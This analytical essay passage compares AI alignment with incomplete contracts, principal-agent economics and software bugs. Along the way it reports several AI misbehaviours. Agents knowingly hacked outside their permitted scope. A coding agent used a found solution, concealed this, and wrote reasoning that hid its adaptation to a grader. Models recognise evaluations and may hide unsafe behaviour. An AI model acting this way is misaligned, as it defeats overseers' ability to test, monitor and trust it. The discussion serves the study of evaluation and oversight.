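Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the formula that rewards an AI system with a contract. A contract might call for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday in return for $200. The parties would not expect delivery if a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten, though the contract mentions neither condition. People leave such conditions out because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because a court couldn't verify some of them. Designers leave things out of rewards for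 similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Economists have studied what to do when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. It may be better to reward the measurable parts less. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary, because paying by test scores would encourage them to prepare pupils for tests and neglect teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might reward speed less so that the car doesn't neglect to cooperate with other drivers, which is harder to score. The theorem about incomplete proxies supports this advice, because the help desk did best when it stopped pushing for speed early.

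The paper's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows her contract has implied terms, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Smith made much the same point in 1985 about buying a refrigerator.

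Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that adding "do not break vases" to the reward would not be enough. If the boxes contained medical equipment for dying patients, nobody would care about the vase. But the vase might be sacred to those patients, who might believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult the norms of the society around them, as the worker does.

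Language models have learned much about those norms from human writing, so a model might be expected to know about the vase, but it may still knock the vase over. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann quotes an agent from METR's investigation as stating that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and the other agents were doing the same.

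The agent's text identified the implied term, but the agent broke it anyway. Human contractors also knowingly break implied terms, and courts, employers and neighbours punish them for it. The paper's comparison with contracts explains very well why instructions have gaps, but it relies on sanctions that may have no equivalent for AI agents.

LaCroix thinks unequal information matters as much as faulty objectives. Economists have shown that a principal who had all the agent's information could in theory write a contract that made the agent do exactly what the principal wanted, even if their goals differed. People who share a goal can still fail if one of them lacks information. At Warsaw, Airbus, Lufthansa and the crew all wanted the aircraft to stop, but the pilots' manual was unclear about what triggered the spoilers.

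In the 2022 draft, LaCroix concluded from this that robust alignment requires language. The argument was that if alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems, and those are mainly problems of information, then solving hard cases takes a very powerful way of passing on information, and only language is powerful enough. Suchman's copier example makes this plausible, since the user could have explained the crooked page to a colleague in a few words. But in the 2026 paper, LaCroix notes that a badly specified objective is enough to cause an alignment problem, whereas conflicting aims alone are not enough to cause a principal-agent problem between people. If so, not every alignment problem is mainly about information.

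Nyrup, who reviewed LaCroix's 2025 textbook, has further doubts about the analogy. The grocer knows what he is putting in the bag, but an AI system doesn't necessarily have any information about its own behaviour. A scanner certainly doesn't, so it had no information about the changed digits that the office worker lacked. LaCroix also counts harm to outsiders, such as environmental damage. Nyrup imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. She had no part in delegating anything, and that exclusion is part of the injustice.

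Nyrup would keep the term "alignment problem" for faulty objectives. That would be tidier, but it would add little for requirements engineers, who already had a good description of faulty objectives. LaCroix's wider version is useful because it raises the question of whom a system is aligned for. Xerox's "normal" setting was fine for a company that wanted small files and bad for a customer who received the wrong floor area. LaCroix concludes that nobody can "solve" alignment once and for all, and that institutions have to keep deciding whose aims count. Deciding this is easier for a system with a narrow purpose that affects few people, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

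Engineers had faced this question too, as Smith's chain from peace to four volts shows. Economics adds the idea that whatever carries out the task may have aims of its own. Jackson and Zave could ignore that possibility because a turnstile has no aims.

### Does "trying" predict anything?

Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding is useful only if it helps explain or predict what a system will do. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that it does. Suppose a military drone shoots a child. It might be unable to aim, or it might have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training examples wore hats and the civilians did not. The drone that can't aim kills only by chance. Better sensors might improve it, but they would make the one that targets hats more dangerous.

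The post applies the same idea to language models that make up facts. If training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know", a model may learn to guess even when it could have said it was unsure. A reader objected that any departure from ideal behaviour would then count as misalignment, including ordinary buggy code. The objection is fair in the case of the drone. An engineer could predict everything the drone does from the rule "shoot people in hats", without saying that it is trying to do anything, just as they could predict what the firefighting alarm will do from the rule about pressure.

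A better test is to give the system the information it was missing. Suppose two assistants bring home apples, one because he thinks the operator likes them and the other because the fruit seller pays him a commission on apples. They behave the same way until the operator says, "I prefer oranges." Then the first assistant buys oranges, and the second looks for an excuse to keep buying apples. If the usual shop closes, the first will look for oranges elsewhere. A rule such as "buy apples" doesn't predict either reaction.

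This test also shows why the distinction isn't useful for a copier, since the only way to tell it that the numbers matter is to choose another setting. Users can tell a language model directly what they want. In a 2025 comparison by METR, a model cheated more when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The agent in the Hugging Face incident had written down that the attack was outside the intended scope. Missing information doesn't look like the main problem in either case, so clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough and developers would have to change the training.

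The test doesn't always give a clear answer. A system might learn a wrong picture of what its operator wants and discount everything the operator says to the contrary. We could describe it as trying to help but badly mistaken, or as trying to do something else. What a model writes about its reasons doesn't settle which description is right either. Hollander describes a case from Anthropic's report on its model Fable 5, in which a coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history, recognised that someone was grading the task, used the solution and didn't mention it to the user. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal workings suggested that its written reasoning partly concealed how it was adapting to the grader.

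Christiano concedes that his definition of alignment is "extremely imprecise". He warns against equating what a system is trying to do with whatever its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had more children, but people do not spend their lives trying to have as many as possible. He thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to define than "trying".

If training can give a system something like an intention, the effect should carry over to situations outside the training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about how Claude should behave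 and why, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped.

Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its scores on that test but not in separate audits. That model is better described as having learned a list of responses than as having an intention. The model trained to give advice had learned something more general, and assuming that it was trying to behave well would have predicted its behaviour in the dilemmas. But these were older models, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Describing a model as "trying" therefore seems to predict some of its behaviour, but how much depends on the training, and nobody can assume that a trained intention will hold in a new situation.

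### Bugs and what is left over

Hollander argues that many alignment failures are much like bugs. He imagines a medical AI system that diagnoses and treats patients. If it fails to recognise a rare disease that it never met in training, it has a bug but isn't misaligned. He then describes six ways in which it could be misaligned:

- It marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this earns a reward and nobody has told it not to.
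- It is careful when a doctor is watching and careless otherwise, because in training the doctors were usually present for the severe cases.
- It prescribes an expensive treatment that its reward favours, and gives a medical justification that it appears to believe.
- It cuts corners openly, although its rules forbid this and it normally follows them.
- It cuts corners and hides this wherever it expects a check.
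- It pursues a hidden aim over a long period, recognises when people are testing it, and changes its behaviour or the evidence they see.

An engineer can fix the first failure by adding a requirement. The careless system has misgeneralised its goal, and testers can expose it by combining a severe case with an absent doctor, a kind of combination that coverage-driven verification produces. Random checks in unusual situations may catch a system that hides things only where it expects somebody to look. Hollander thinks only the last failure falls outside the overlap between alignment problems and bugs, because that system adapts to the testing itself.

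Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, also single out a "strategic" kind of misalignment, but they mean something different by it. They begin by objecting that the usual definition makes all technology unsafe. For example, people who bred cattle and built petrol engines changed the climate without intending to. They argue that any theory of alignment that counts such cases as misalignment has no boundaries and is therefore useless.

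They draw the boundary using the mathematics of learning. A system that learns from data chooses a rule h to solve this problem:

minimise the average of loss(x, y, h(x)), with examples (x, y) drawn from D

Here x might be a photograph, y its correct label and D the collection from which the examples come. D stays the same whatever rule the system tries. A system that learns from experience chooses a policy π, a way of acting:

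maximise the average of R(s), with histories s drawn from P(π)

R is the reward, and the histories are sequences of events in the world. The histories depend on π, so the system can improve its score by changing those events. If it changes people in this way while it is learning, the paper calls the misalignment strategic. If the harm comes only later, as an unplanned side effect of using the finished system, the paper calls it agnostic and doesn't regard it as an AI problem.

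One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on public roads and is rewarded for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed, with nobody inside to disturb them. In another example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy learns that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually talks its users into a careless life.

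Hollander would presumably put both examples in his first category, since the systems hide nothing and the rewards left something out. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the examples are strategic because the systems change people's behaviour to score better. They prove that learning from data alone can't be strategic in their sense. The alarm, the A320 and the scanner don't learn at all, so any harm they do is agnostic.

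The 2020 definition leaves out Hollander's hardest case. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that familiarity with tests can make a model look safer than it is. Training on texts is learning from data, so by the 2020 definition it can't be strategic. But if what a model reads can change how it behaves in a test, learning from data is less reassuring than the proof implies.

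Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that people can check in reasonable time whether a policy learned in a simulator is aligned, as long as a human judge can recognise a bad outcome. They admit that a judge might not notice the chatbot's effect on its users. A system that behaved well in the simulator but badly outside it would be a further problem, because the judge would see no bad outcome in the simulator.

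### When a system can recognise a test

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares alignment with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also have to show that rare disasters will not happen. Navaie thinks alignment adds one problem that those fields largely do not face: advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation.

Cheating on a test is not new. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, and investigators could eventually find out what they had done and why. A trained model might learn to recognise tests without anyone asking it to, and there may be no specific line of code responsible for that behaviour.

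An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system always passes a certain test, and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. If the system passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose an unsafe system recognises the test nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. After a pass, the chance that it is unsafe is still about 18 percent. Repeating the test will hardly help if the system recognises it from the same clue every time, whereas each repetition would provide more evidence about an ordinary device.

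Navaie goes too far when he writes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. In this example a pass never makes the system look worse, because unsafe systems don't pass more often than safe ones. A pass would be suspicious only if deceptive systems passed more often than honest ones, which might happen if honest systems made occasional mistakes that deceptive ones were careful to avoid.

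The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for this problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also studied how well the models could tell a test from real use. AISI called the results encouraging initial evidence, but noted that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which the tests might not catch.

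Recognition has since become common in at least one model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test, since a model might notice that a scenario is artificial and still act as it would anywhere else. But the testers can't easily find out, because they would need a situation that the model took to be real.

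Tests also miss problems for ordinary reasons. After its own models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope, to see whether a model goes outside it. This change suggests that the earlier tests, like those of the delivery robot, didn't include the situation that would have revealed the problem, which is a gap engineers know how to deal with. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

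Hollander treats this as a question of diagnosis. If testers of a capable AI system stop finding new problems, the risk may be low, the search may be stuck, or the system may be adapting to the tests. Fixing the simpler faults first leaves fewer innocent explanations for whatever remains. He also suggests examining earlier saved versions of the model, since a system would probably have to learn to deceive gradually, and half-learned deception should be easier to catch. He reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5 had not found any deception carried on over a long period, although a deceptive system might evade such monitoring.

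METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how little anyone can currently rely on test results. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, as the company had claimed. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training, and it wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

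Measurements on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and developers can similarly monitor AI agents during real work, often by having one model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Monitoring also doesn't avoid the problem completely, because a system that can recognise a test may also be able to recognise when it is being monitored.
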